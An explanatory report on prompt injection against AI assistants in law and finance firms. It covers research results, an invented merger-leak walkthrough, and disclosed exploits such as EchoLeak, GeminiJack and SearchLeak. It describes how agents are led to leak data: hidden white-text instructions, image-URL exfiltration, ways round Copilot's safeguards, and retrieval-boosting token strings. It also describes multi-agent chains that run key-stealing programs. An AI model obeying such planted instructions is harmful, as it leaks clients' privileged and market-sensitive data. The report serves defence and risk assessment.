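# Prompt injection and confidential data in legal and financial firms

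## What is prompt injection, and which confidential data does it put at risk?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built on a language model. The attacker places text in the model's input, and the model follows instructions in that text that neither its user nor its operator gave. The text can arrive through a chat box or in a contract, email or web page that the model reads during ordinary work. Law firms and financial firms have particular reason to worry about attacks through documents, because they use the same AI products to work with confidential files and to read documents that outsiders wrote.

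### What the model reads

A language model takes in text and produces more text, such as an answer to a question. Its context is all the text it has at that moment, and in a commercial product several people have usually written parts of it. The operator, the company that builds or runs the product, writes standing instructions (a "system prompt") that describe the job, such as answering questions about the client's files and citing the page. The user types a question. The software then searches a store of documents and adds whatever matches to the context, a step known as retrieval. If a lawyer asks who pays when a closing is delayed, the model may receive the operator's instructions, the lawyer's one-line question and eight pages of a draft agreement, most of which the other side's lawyers wrote.

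All of this reaches the model in the same form. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* explains that software adds the user's words to the system prompt and gives the model the result as a single command. Software adds retrieved pages in the same way. In *Prompt Injection Hacking* (2026), the American lawyers Joel Bush and Charles Gray point out that nothing enforces a boundary between the trusted instructions and the material for analysis. Developers train models to tell the two apart, which makes mistakes less likely but doesn't rule them out.

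An assistant is a product built on a language model that answers questions over a firm's documents or messages. An agent is an assistant that can also take actions through tools, for example by sending email or opening web pages. A misled assistant mostly gives its user a bad answer, whereas a misled agent can send the client list to a stranger. (The line is less comfortable than it sounds. Some plain assistants can leak too, because displaying a picture may mean contacting an outside server.)

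### Direct and indirect injection

In direct injection, the attacker types the text straight into the product. In the best-known early case, in September 2022, Riley Goodside posted a playful experiment with GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. Goodside instructed GPT-3 to translate a text from English into French, but the text was a request to forget the translation and print a silly phrase. GPT-3 printed the phrase, and did so again after Goodside added a warning that the text might contain tricks.

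The next day, the software developer Simon Willison named the weakness in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). Jonathan Cefalu of the company Preamble had already reported it to OpenAI that May as "command injection". Willison took the name from SQL injection, an old attack on programs that build database commands by pasting in whatever a user types. If the user types a command where the program expects a name, the database executes it. Programmers solved that problem by sending the command and the data to the database separately. Willison hoped for a similar solution for language models, but by April 2023 he had concluded that it was extremely difficult, if not impossible, given how current models are built.

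Unlike Goodside's attack, indirect injection targets a model that someone else is using. The attacker puts instructions into content that the model will later read, and never needs to touch the victim's system. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives a mild example in which a user asks an AI product to find apartments that meet certain criteria, and one landlord has written into a listing an instruction to recommend that apartment whatever the user prefers. If the attack works, the user gets a poor recommendation and probably never learns why.

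Indirect prompt injection dates from February 2023, when Greshake, Endres and colleagues described it in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing chatbot and their own test applications built on GPT-4. They realized that an attacker could plant text wherever retrieval was likely to pick it up, for example by publishing a web page and waiting, or by emailing someone whose software reads the inbox. They found that Bing's chatbot, when it read the page open in a user's browser, would act on text the user could not see.

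Two of the harms that Greshake and colleagues listed are directly relevant to professional firms. The first is data theft through an assistant that reads email, has access to personal information and can send messages. In early 2023, they wrote only that such attacks "could be possible". The second is a false summary of another party's document, which leaks no data but may cause a lawyer who relies on it to miss a clause.

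Newcomers often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which users themselves try to get a model to break its maker's rules, for instance by coaxing out a recipe for a weapon. On Willison's definitions, jailbreaking targets the safety filters inside a model, while prompt injection targets an application that joins trusted instructions with untrusted text. Where no such joining happens, there is no prompt injection. Usage has been untidy, all the same. An early entry on the subject, OWASP's *LLM01*, gave "jailbreaking" as another name for direct injection. (OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit that publishes ranked lists of software risks.)

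The distinction matters because a successful jailbreak mostly embarrasses the vendor, while a successful injection harms the user or the user's client. Willison complains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss injection as somebody else's problem. A firm buying software can also confuse them. A model's refusal to discuss explosives is weak evidence that it will resist injection, because an instruction to look up a client's file and email it to an address looks like ordinary office work.

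OWASP ranked prompt injection first in its 2025 list of risks to applications built on language models, and first again in August 2026. For the newer edition, OWASP (2026) checked its experts' judgement against thousands of recorded incidents. By incident counts alone, prompt injection would not have made the top ten, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP's explanation is that security teams work hard to stop it, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. That may well be right, but the counts would also fall short of the ranking if practitioners overrated the danger, and the counts alone are not enough to tell which is true. OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that it had not yet seen significant adoption of the technique by attackers.

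Disclosure of sensitive information, which OWASP defines to include privileged and proprietary data, ranks second. The experts' ranking closely matches the incident record here. In the typical incident, however, users put sensitive data into a model by accident and it later appears in someone's conversation, so the record should not be used as proof about injection. "Excessive agency", OWASP's term for giving a model more tools, access rights or independence than its job requires, rose from sixth place to third, the largest rise near the top of the list.

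### The three conditions for a leak

A model can obey a stranger's instruction without leaking any data. In June 2025 Willison used the name "lethal trifecta" for three conditions that together make a leak possible. The system has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and an outbound channel. Untrusted content is any text that someone outside the firm could have written or altered. An outbound channel is a route by which data can leave, such as an email, a web request, a link or an image that loads from a remote server.

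In another of OpenAI's examples, a user asks an agent to deal with the emails that came in overnight. One is from an attacker, and its text misleads the agent into searching the mailbox for bank statements and sending them to the attacker.

The attack would fail if any one of three conditions were missing. If the agent had no access to the bank statements, it might still follow the message's instructions, but it would have nothing worth sending. If it could read the statements but handled only mail from colleagues, none of whom had pasted in anything from outside, the attacker could not get an instruction to the model. If it could read both the statements and the attacker's email but could not send anything out, it might display the statements in its answer, but only the user who owns them would see it.

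The leak needs all three steps, so breaking any of them stops it, however easily the model is deceived. An agent with no outbound channel loses no data even when an attacker's instructions deceive it, whereas a filter for hostile text has to be right every time, including against wordings nobody has seen before. Willison writes in his posts on exfiltration attacks, which carry data out of a system, that cutting one of the three is the only reliable protection against this kind of theft, and that the outbound channel is generally the easiest to cut. Vendors seem to agree in practice, since when researchers report such a flaw, the vendor usually closes the route by which the data left.

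Bush and Gray are a little more careful, writing in one place that removing a condition "materially reduces or eliminates" the worst outcome. Their caution makes sense because it is hard to be sure that a condition has been removed. An agent without email may still load images. A database that looks purely internal may take in text from a form on the firm's public website. Willison also warns that customers can create all three conditions themselves by connecting tools from different makers, each of which looks harmless alone. No single vendor can then fix the combination.

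Some jobs need all three conditions at once. In November 2025, Willison discussed a guideline for such jobs called the "Agents Rule of Two", which uses a similar set of three properties. Under it, the agent should not work on its own, and at a minimum a person or some other reliable check has to approve what it does. Removing a condition protects only the data. An agent that cannot send anything can still give its user the false summary that Greshake and colleagues described.

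### What the firms hold, and whose documents they read

A law firm's most sensitive information is its advice to clients. Legal privilege protects communications between lawyer and client from compelled disclosure, so a client can admit the weak points of a case without having to reveal that admission to the other side. If these communications leak, the opponent may learn the client's real view of the case, and the two sides may then dispute whether the communications are still privileged. In many American courts, that depends partly on whether the lawyers had taken reasonable precautions.

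Deal documents are sensitive in a different way, because their value often lies in a single number or date. A buyer's file may record the highest price its board has approved, and a seller who knew that figure would have little reason to accept less. If one of the companies has publicly traded shares, even the existence of the deal is likely to be material non-public information, meaning unpublished information that would move a security's price if known. Banks hold a great deal of this information, as do the law firms that draft merger agreements and the accountants who see results before the market does. Someone with no connection to either side of the deal could profit from a leak.

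Client account data includes balances, holdings, transaction histories, identity documents and payment details. A single client's record is worth less than information about a pending merger, but a bank or wealth manager holds very many records, and they are useful for fraud. In all of these cases, clients bear most of the loss, although they had no say in how the firm set up its software.

The same firms cannot avoid untrusted content. Litigators read pleadings, letters and evidence from an opponent who wants them to lose. Deal lawyers read drafts edited by the counterparty and thousands of files uploaded by a seller for inspection. A lender reads an applicant's accounts, and a compliance team reads passports and company records from people it does not yet have reason to trust. These documents are long and dull, so they are the reading that firms most want to hand to an assistant.

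In August 2026, SC Media's *Man banned from electronic filing after hiding AI prompt injection* reported that a plaintiff suing the New York Bariatric Group had put instructions in white, three-point type into a filing, hoping that any AI system reviewing it would side with him. The judge called it "serious litigation abuse" and banned him from filing electronically. The man wanted a favorable ruling rather than confidential data, but the case shows how easily someone can place text in front of an opponent's or a court's software. In Poland, Rzeczpospolita's *Biała czcionka na białym tle pułapką na prawnika* (2026), an interview with the security specialist Łukasz Nowatkowski, warned lawyers about similar white-on-white text in contracts and about AI agents with overly broad access rights.

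Bush and Gray think that the greater danger may lie outside the courtroom. A lawyer who hides instructions in a filing risks professional discipline, but professional rules don't bind a business rival who hides them in a demand letter, hoping that the recipient's software will overlook a problem or disclose something confidential. The rival may still face civil liability. Bush and Gray add that lawyers who rely on AI tools without safeguards may be failing in their duties of competence and supervision.

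A litigator has to read the other side's filings, and a bank cannot sensibly lend to a business without looking at its accounts. An assistant is also of little use to either without access to the client's file. A system that reads both kinds of material therefore meets two of Willison's three conditions, exposure to untrusted content and access to private data. The firm's main options are to split the work between separate systems or control what information can get out.

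## Why does a model follow instructions in a document it was only asked to read?

To summarize a contract, a model has to read every sentence in it, including any that the other side wrote to influence the model. A lawyer can easily distinguish the request from the contract, but the model receives both as one long sequence. Its training alone, rather than any fixed rule, determines which parts it acts on.

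### One sequence of tokens

Software first splits the context into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The model calculates which token is likely to come next, adds it to the end and repeats. The word "send" starts out as the same list of numbers whether a partner typed it or an opponent put it in an exhibit. At each step, the model combines information from the earlier tokens through a process called attention, which gives some tokens more weight than others. The standard design doesn't set the weight of an outsider's words to zero, and if it did, the model couldn't summarize them.

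Developers put tags around each part of the text to show its role, such as the operator's standing instructions, the user's message, the model's own reasoning or the output of a tool, which includes web pages and retrieved files. They then train the model to rank the operator above the user and to treat tool output only as information. But the tags are tokens in the same sequence as the text they label, and the model follows them only as far as its training has taught it to. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such labels as useful engineering that does not create "a hard security boundary".

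Legal documents make it harder than most documents do for a model to tell which instructions to follow. A contract consists largely of commands (the seller shall deliver, the buyer shall pay), which a good assistant reports without carrying out. It also has to carry out the law firm partner's commands, which are worded in much the same way.

### Where the SQL comparison breaks down

Programmers prevent SQL injection with parameterized queries, which keep the command separate from the data. The command contains blanks, and the database interprets the command before filling them in, so whatever a user types is treated only as a value. If a customer enters a database command as a surname, the database looks for a customer with that surname.

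This works because SQL has a grammar, so a program can determine exactly where the command ends and the value begins. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) lists prompt injection as the latest in a family of attacks that exploit confusion between control and data. It gives a fix for the older attacks but marks prompt injection as "open". Ordinary language has no grammar that separates instructions from information, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

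In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that comparing the two problems is dangerous. David C had noticed that security professionals with a background in websites tended to assume the problems were alike, and so to expect a fix like the parameterized query. That fix works because a database treats instructions and data differently, and the query can enforce the difference. In a language model, David C writes, "there is only ever 'next token'". Training a model to prefer instructions over data, or highlighting the data for it, tries to add a distinction that the underlying technology doesn't have.

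David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer access rights tricks into using its greater access on their behalf. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that a language model will stay confusable. Its owner should therefore limit the harm it can do when misled, he argues, and should not use one where the remaining risk is intolerable.

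The SQL comparison identifies the cause correctly but not the remedy. An older attack, the buffer overflow, may be a better guide. An attacker supplies so much data that it spills into memory where the computer keeps its instructions, and the computer runs it. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) points out that containing these attacks took about three decades and many partial defenses in hardware, operating systems and programming languages. LLRX's *Prompt Injection*, an article for lawyers, states that conventional software keeps code strictly separate from data. It should, but programmers spent much of those three decades establishing that separation.

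### How a model sorts out who is speaking

Models can follow instructions in a document even when developers tag the text and train them to heed the tags. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, proposed that models identify the source of a passage mainly by how it sounds and only weakly by its tag. On this hypothesis, a command in a web page works because it reads like something a user would type. They call this error "role confusion."

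To test this, Ye and colleagues needed a measurement from inside the model. They used a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property of the text from the numbers a model has computed partway through its work. They trained it on neutral passages from the web, wrapping each passage in five different role tags in turn. The words were identical under every tag, so the probe could learn only the tag's effect on those numbers. Ordinary conversations would not have worked as training data, because the user's text in them both carries the user's tag and sounds like a user, and the probe could have learned from either.

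They then applied the probe to a short conversation about gardening. With the correct tags in place, the probe gave the model's reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning. The average was 83% when they removed every tag and 85% when they tagged the entire conversation as the user's text. The probe was trained only on tags but was responding to style, which suggests that the model represents tags and style internally in much the same way.

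The case closest to a hostile document is text that sounds like a user but is tagged as tool output. Ye and colleagues tested this on four models using 200 real conversations. The probes gave the text a 76–88% probability of being the user's, depending on the model, and never more than a 20% probability of being a tool's. If the tags had determined the result, the probes would have classed almost all of the text as tool output.

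The measurement also predicted whether an attack would succeed. In 1,000 trials, an agent with access to a private file had to summarize a web page containing a command to send the file away. The command stayed the same while the text around it varied. The attack succeeded in 2% of trials where the probe rated the command least like user text, and in 70% of trials where the rating was most like user text. This rating was available before the model began its answer.

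A further experiment makes it less likely that this correlation has some other cause. The researchers wrote passages that imitated a model's own reasoning and placed them in the input. When another model rephrased the passages, keeping the argument but removing the characteristic style, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Absurd justifications worked about as well as plausible ones (60% against 63%).

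The probe results come from four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and the largest commercial models may behave differently. There is also evidence that models hold some information about which text is an instruction. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) tested whether a classifier could tell instructions from data using a model's internal state when formatting, such as quotation marks, was misleading. The classifier scored about 0.92, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, while a classifier using only the formatting scored 0.51. This is compatible with the probe results, because misleading quotation marks are much less deceptive than a convincing imitation of the user. Together, the two results suggest that a model may carry a usable signal about what is an instruction and still not act on it.

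### When a request looks routine

In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) measured the same weakness by counting leaks. They gave an agent a made-up secret that unlocked nothing and a policy that forbade revealing it to the user or sending it anywhere except one trusted address. They then asked the agent to summarize a web page. The tools only recorded what the agent tried to do, so no data left the machine. The researchers ran each test with a clean page and again with one containing an attack. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent kept the secret in the clean run and leaked it in the attack run.

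The tests began with ten kinds of attack, most of them fairly blunt. The next set had eight pages, all with the same effect if the model obeyed them. Seven presented the leak as a routine part of the job, and the eighth was a plain version for comparison.

| Model | Leaks with blunt attacks | Leaks with the routine-looking family |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 40.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 10.0% | 62.5% |
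| Qwen2.5 7B | 10.0% | 62.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.5% | 62.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22.0% | 86.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 26.0% | 27.5% |

GPT-4o looks safe in one column but leaks in two out of five runs in the other. Mistral is the exception, which Rahman and Kim treat as an unexplained anomaly.

The averages are less reliable than their decimal places imply. When the researchers rewrote one successful page in five ways, the success rates against GPT-4o ranged from 0% to 100%, with a mean of 52%. An attacker who could try three of those versions would have succeeded about 96% of the time. The researchers also wrote thirteen new pages meant to look routine and predicted that some would work, but none produced a leak in 130 trials. Evidently, a page needs more than a routine tone to succeed, and the researchers could not say in advance what else it needed.

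To test whether the attacks were overcoming the agent's confidentiality policy, Rahman and Kim removed the policy and ran GPT-4o again. The blunt attacks still failed every time. The routine-looking ones succeeded in 38.1% of trials, compared with 31.9% in the matching run with the policy. That difference is small enough to be chance, so the policy had almost no effect. Rahman and Kim conclude that the model followed the planted instruction because it mistook it for part of its task, not because the attack persuaded it to abandon a refusal.

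This should concern a law firm, because telling the assistant to keep client information confidential is a natural precaution. A broader policy stopped the leaks in 120 trials, but only when it included a catch-all clause covering disclosure in any form. Without that clause, a policy that named specific forbidden behaviors let through 48.8%.

In another test, GPT-4o mini judged whether a page contained an instruction to disclose a secret. It flagged all 80 attack pages it was given and none of the clean ones. As an agent, the same model had leaked in 62.5% of trials. The judge's prompt told it what to look for, so this is a best case. Still, the result fits the probe evidence that a model can contain the information needed to spot an instruction but fail to use it while doing another task.

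All six models are old or small by the standards of late 2026, and the agent took only one step per trial. The finished ChatGPT product also resisted all 48 valid attempts with similar pages. Rahman and Kim could not tell whether this was due to a different model, a filter or something else in the product.

### Text that only the model sees

A Word file or a typical PDF stores text together with directions for displaying it, including its color, size and position. A screen or printer follows the directions, so white letters on a white page are invisible to a human reader. Software that prepares the document for a model usually extracts the text and discards most of the directions. The model then receives the white sentence as ordinary text, with no sign that a human reader would have missed it.

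Web pages can also contain text that the browser never displays. Fortune (2025) reported that soon after OpenAI launched its Atlas browser, researchers showed that a few words hidden in a Google Doc could change what its agent did. David C gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains a hidden instruction to approve the application. LLRX adds that instructions can be hidden in metadata, the descriptive information stored with a file, which few people open. The plaintiff who put three-point white type in his court filing relied on the same difference between what a page shows and the text it contains.

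Hiding an instruction makes a person less likely to notice it, but doesn't make the model more likely to follow it. In Rahman and Kim's blunt tests, instructions hidden in a web page's code failed against all three models for which they gave a breakdown. LLRX notes that an attacker doesn't need to hide the instruction, which can sit in visible prose or in a quoted email. In a data room with thousands of files, people may be no more likely to notice a sentence in black type on page 140 than one in white. Searching for invisible text is worth doing, but it doesn't fix the underlying weakness.

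### Is the fault permanent?

Many specialists think prompt injection cannot be fully solved, at least for models built as they are now. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the attacks, reports broad agreement that it is "not solvable, only containable". In *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (2026), Poireault reported that OWASP's Ariel Fogel had called it an "unresolved problem" in the architecture of generative AI. OpenAI wrote in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that it expected to work on the problem "for years to come" and that the problem, much like scams aimed at people, was unlikely ever to be fully solved.

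Pant and colleagues went further. They ask that decisions such as whether to use a tool depend only on what untrusted text means, not on irrelevant details of how someone has encoded it, and they offer a proof that current designs can't guarantee this. Their argument has three parts.

One part of the proof limits how well anything inside the model could tell trusted from untrusted text. If the two are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is ½ × (1 − TV). TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the model's internal representations of the two kinds of text are, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). At a TV of 0.98, even the best possible detector would be wrong 1% of the time, and the error reaches zero only if the representations never overlap. The proof also relies on attention, which carries untrusted text into the same calculation that produces the decision. Lastly,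 one meaning can be encoded in endless ways, and training can cover only a finite number of them.

Pant and colleagues' theorem assumes, without proof, that the two kinds of text overlap in the internal states that matter most. The property they study also differs slightly from the absence of prompt injection, because a model that obeyed a planted instruction in every possible encoding would satisfy it. The theorem rules out a guarantee but does not establish how often attacks succeed, so a failure rate of one in a billion would be consistent with it.

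Pant and colleagues also list designs that escape it, such as processing trusted and untrusted text separately, or leaving decisions about tools to a program outside the model. *Origin Is All You Need* (2026) proposes a model that keeps a label on each piece of text throughout its computation, showing where the text came from, and uses the labels to limit how far one source can influence another. If such designs prove practical, the missing boundary is a design choice. The software would still need to apply the right labels, which is difficult when a colleague forwards an email from an opponent.

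More optimistic researchers rely on training. Wallace and colleagues proposed in 2024 that models should learn an "instruction hierarchy", in which the system's instructions outrank the user's and tool output comes last. OpenAI later added a level for the developer's instructions, between the system's and the user's. In *IH-Challenge* (2026), Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini on conflicts between these levels. During training, another model wrote a low-ranking message meant to make GPT-5 Mini break a high-ranking rule, then revised it based on whether it worked. A simple program graded the answers, so the attacking text could not influence the grading.

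Afterwards, paid human attackers who could revise their attempts succeeded on 11.7% of tasks, down from 36.2%, even though they made more attempts per task. The share of prompt injections the model resisted rose from 44% to 100% on one fixed set, but only from 88% to 91% on another. When the researchers trained an attacking model specifically against the improved GPT-5 Mini, the attacker's success rate started low but climbed.

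The hierarchy also has a gap, which the Framing Gap results help explain. As Guo and colleagues define the rule, a model ignores a low-ranking instruction only when it conflicts with a higher-ranking one. The model may not treat a planted request as a conflict if it looks like another routine step.

Results from the newest models are better still. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that attacks using forged reasoning, the kind Ye and colleagues studied, succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been trained against an automated attacker. The Decoder reported that no attacks on Claude Opus 5's browser agent succeeded in Anthropic's 129 test scenarios. Willison (2026), who had long been pessimistic, agreed that the labs' training appears to make attacks much harder after about 6,000 emails failed to extract a secret from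 one person's assistant. He still wouldn't deploy a system in which a successful injection could do irreversible damage.

Ye and colleagues are wary of such progress because they think current models mostly resist attacks that resemble ones from their training, rather than correctly identifying the text as a document. This leaves the models open to attacks that look new. A model that has learned to distrust requests to send files will also sometimes distrust a partner who really wants a file sent. OpenAI found that its own training did not increase needless refusals, which is evidence against this second problem but not the first. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reported a case in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warned that a large collection of attacks may be one attack repeated many times.

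In *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), OpenAI compares prompt injection to manipulating employees, and expects that a maximally intelligent model would resist it better than a person. That may well happen. Firms already trust employees with confidential files even though a clever caller can fool them, and they limit what any one employee can do alone.

The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because one is discussing whether prompt injection can be ruled out and the other how often it succeeds. Schneier (2026) holds both views in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, writing that prevention is impossible in general while "we are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases". A low success rate protects a firm less as the number of hostile documents grows. LLRX calculates that if each attempt has a 0.01% chance of success, 10,000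 independent attempts give about a 63% chance of at least one leak. Real attempts are not independent, since an attacker who finds a wording that works can send it to every firm using the same product.

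## How does confidential data get out once an assistant has been misled?

A planted instruction leads to a leak only if the outside text containing it enters the firm's systems, retrieval brings that text into the model's context, the model follows the instruction, the assistant gathers private data, and the data leaves through an outbound channel. Willison's three conditions make these five steps possible. Some of the steps are much easier to block reliably than others.

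### A leak in a merger, link by link

In this invented example, a law firm represents Northgate, which wants to buy Larkfield, an industrial pump maker. Northgate has offered $365 million, but its board would pay up to $410 million, according to a memo in the firm's deal file. Larkfield has uploaded 6,000 documents to a data room, an online store of documents for the buyer's lawyers to inspect. The firm's assistant can search both the data room and the deal file, and it displays its answers in a web browser. On page 31 of a supply agreement, someone on the seller's side has added an instruction for any AI system that reads it. An associate who doesn't know about the instruction asks the assistant which suppliers could cancel their contracts if Larkfield is sold.

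The instruction was in documents that the firm had asked for. Deleting invisible text would not have removed it if it was in ordinary black type. The firm could have loaded the data room into a separate assistant with no access to the deal file. That assistant would still have received the instruction, but it could not have disclosed the board memo.

Next, the assistant looks for passages that bear on the associate's question. In a common design, the software cuts each document into passages, and an embedding model turns each passage into a long list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The software converts the question in the same way and scores every passage by its cosine similarity to the question:

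sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

In this formula, q is the list for the question, d is the list for the passage, and the score runs from −1 to 1. The software adds the highest-scoring passages, perhaps five, to the context. The passage on page 31 will be included if it scores higher than the fifth-best of the others, which is quite likely because both it and the question concern supply agreements. Retrieval ranks passages by relevance, so a hostile passage can rank highly if it is relevant. A search limited to contracts that a colleague had already checked would have excluded this one.

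The model then either treats the planted sentence as contract text or acts on it. In the first case, the attack stops. Ideally, the model would also tell the firm that the supply agreement contains an instruction addressed to software, so the firm would know that someone had attempted an attack.

If the model acts on the instruction, the assistant still has to find something worth taking. The attacker doesn't know what the board memo contains, or even whether there is one. The assistant searches the deal file using the associate's access rights, and the software lets it open the memo because the associate is entitled to read it. The access rights are set correctly, but they don't determine whether a sentence in the seller's contract should cause the assistant to open the memo.

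The associate's question needed only the data room. Had the firm limited the search to the data room for that task, the assistant could not have fetched the memo. (The limit would have to cover the conversation as well. If the associate had discussed the memo with the assistant ten minutes earlier, the price would already be in the context.)

Finally, the figure has to reach the attacker. A web address can contain extra text after the site's name, and the server that receives a request can record the whole address. Browsers also load images automatically. If the assistant's answer includes an image on the attacker's server, and the image's address contains the number 410, the browser sends the attacker the number when it loads the image. Limiting the volume of outgoing data wouldn't help, because the secret is only three digits long. The leak would have failed if the assistant could display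 only plain text, or if the browser had refused to contact any outside server on the assistant's behalf.

The associate receives a correct list of suppliers and perhaps a broken image. No file is missing and no password has changed, but Larkfield's negotiators now know they can hold out for another $45 million.

The firm can't be sure how the model will behave, but access to the deal file and the loading of images depend on ordinary software, which engineers can inspect and repair. Those two links are therefore the natural places to stop a leak, provided the software works as its makers believe, which it often didn't in the published cases.

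### Whether ordinary questions bring up planted text

Many tests of prompt injection skip the retrieval step. Rahman and Kim, for example, told their agent which web page to summarize, so the planted text was certain to reach the model. In a real firm, the assistant would have to retrieve one hostile email from among many thousands of harmless ones. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this would happen.

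The researchers used eleven public collections of documents, on subjects including finance and medicine, ranging in size from about 26,000 to 8.8 million documents. For each of 100 questions per collection, they added a single hostile item to the collection and checked whether it appeared among the top five results. When the item was a plain instruction, it never appeared in any collection, because it had nothing to do with the question and genuine documents outranked it.

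The researchers then added a short run of computer-generated words to the item so that it would match one particular question. Five to ten tokens were enough for nearly perfect retrieval in seven of the collections. In two harder ones, about fifteen tokens usually brought the retrieval rate above 80%. The size of the collection made no visible difference, but an item was harder to push into the top five when many genuine documents closely matched the question. In the largest collection, the fifth-best genuine document had an average similarity score of 0.75 where the attack succeeded and 0.82 where it failed.

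Preparing the text cost as little as 21 cents per question, so an attacker needs little money. The attacker must guess roughly what someone will ask, although rewording the question reduced retrieval by less than 10% in most collections. The attacker also needs some idea of which embedding model the target uses, because text prepared for one model did not always work on another. In one pairing, it reached the top five results only 10% of the time.

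Chang and colleagues then tested the whole chain on real emails from Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. They had the language model Claude Sonnet 4 write ten questions based on one user's email history, such as how the company checked deals and confirmed them with brokers. They then planted one email for each question. In the most serious test, the planted email was meant to make the system run a program that would copy the user's SSH keys, which are files used to log in to other computers.

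With a single agent built on GPT-4o, the specially prepared emails succeeded in only 2–4% of runs. When several agents shared the work, the rate rose to 72–80%. The researchers suggest that the agent running the program trusted it because it came from another agent, and never received the email behind it. If they are right, dividing a job among several agents can remove protection. A firm that splits its work between systems, as the Northgate example recommends, therefore has to control what passes between them.

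These experiments cover only searches based on similarity scores. Many products add a keyword search or use a second model to re-sort the results, and Chang and colleagues acknowledge that either might weaken the attack. GPT-4o is also an old model now. The retrieval result should remain valid longer than the others because it depends on the search software, not on how well the model resists injected instructions.

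The finding that plain planted text never came up is less reassuring for due diligence than for an ordinary mailbox. The instruction on page 31 is inside a real supply agreement, so a search is more likely to return it. Lawyers also often want every document in a data room reviewed, and then the assistant reads all 6,000, including any that a search would have left out as irrelevant.

### Leaks that researchers demonstrated in office assistants

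In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, completed the whole chain in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. They named the flaw EchoLeak, reported it to Microsoft at the time, and published the details that June, after Microsoft had dealt with it (SiliconANGLE, *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot*, 2025).

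Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mailboxes, stored files and chat messages. Only employees can use it, but an outsider could start the attack just by sending an employee an email. When the employee later asked Copilot about something to which the email seemed relevant, Copilot retrieved it, followed its instructions and put private data into the address of an image. The browser automatically requested that address, sending the data out with the request.

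Microsoft had not left this route unguarded. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes four safeguards that the researchers got past:

- A classifier screened incoming text for prompt injection, but the email read like ordinary guidance to a member of staff.
- Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but its filter did not recognize every way of writing one.
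- The browser loaded images only from a list of approved sites, but one of them, a Microsoft Teams service, would fetch content from other addresses on request.
- Copilot normally names the sources behind an answer, but the researchers got it to leave out the email.

The first failure resembles the weakness Rahman and Kim measured, in which a planted request passes as routine work. The second and third are conventional programming problems, which a company can fix even if the model remains just as easy to fool.

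EchoLeak could expose anything in Copilot's context, including the earlier conversation and any files or messages that Copilot had retrieved. The attack is called "zero-click" because the victim did not have to open the email or click on anything, but they did have to use Copilot as they normally would.

TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot targeted in first “zero-click” attack on an AI agent* reported that Microsoft repaired the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. According to Ravia, Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected. The researchers knew of no setting that a customer's administrators could have used to prevent the attack. Microsoft's fix confirms that the flaw was real, but Aim sold protection against this kind of attack, so readers have reason for some caution about its larger claims, such as having found the first practical attack on an application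 built on a language model.

In December 2025, Noma Security disclosed a similar flaw, GeminiJack, in Gemini Enterprise, Google's assistant for searching a company's documents and messages. An outsider could plant instructions in a shared document, calendar invitation or email, and an employee's routine search would bring them into the assistant's context. Here too, an image request sent the results to the outsider, without the employee clicking on anything. Google responded by changing how the assistant worked with its underlying search system.

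In the next major Copilot case, described in *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026), researchers at the security company Varonis exploited links to Copilot's search page. A link could contain a search question, so a user who clicked it went straight to the answer. Copilot treated the text in the link as instructions to follow, not just as words to search for, so an attacker could write instructions and have the victim submit them with one click. The attack did not require Copilot to retrieve a hostile document.

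Two further weaknesses let the data out. Copilot neutralized dangerous formatting only after it had finished writing an answer, but the browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so the browser had already requested the image before the cleanup ran. The page also restricted images to approved sites, but one of these was Bing, whose image search would fetch a picture from any address it received. Bing therefore passed the data on to the attacker's server.

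Taler says an attacker could reach emails, meeting details and any indexed files that the victim could open, such as earnings reports and acquisition plans. Those two would interest anyone looking for material non-public information. The published demonstration extracted only the title of one email, which contained a security code. Even a single title can be valuable, because a login code can give access to an account and a subject line can reveal a merger.

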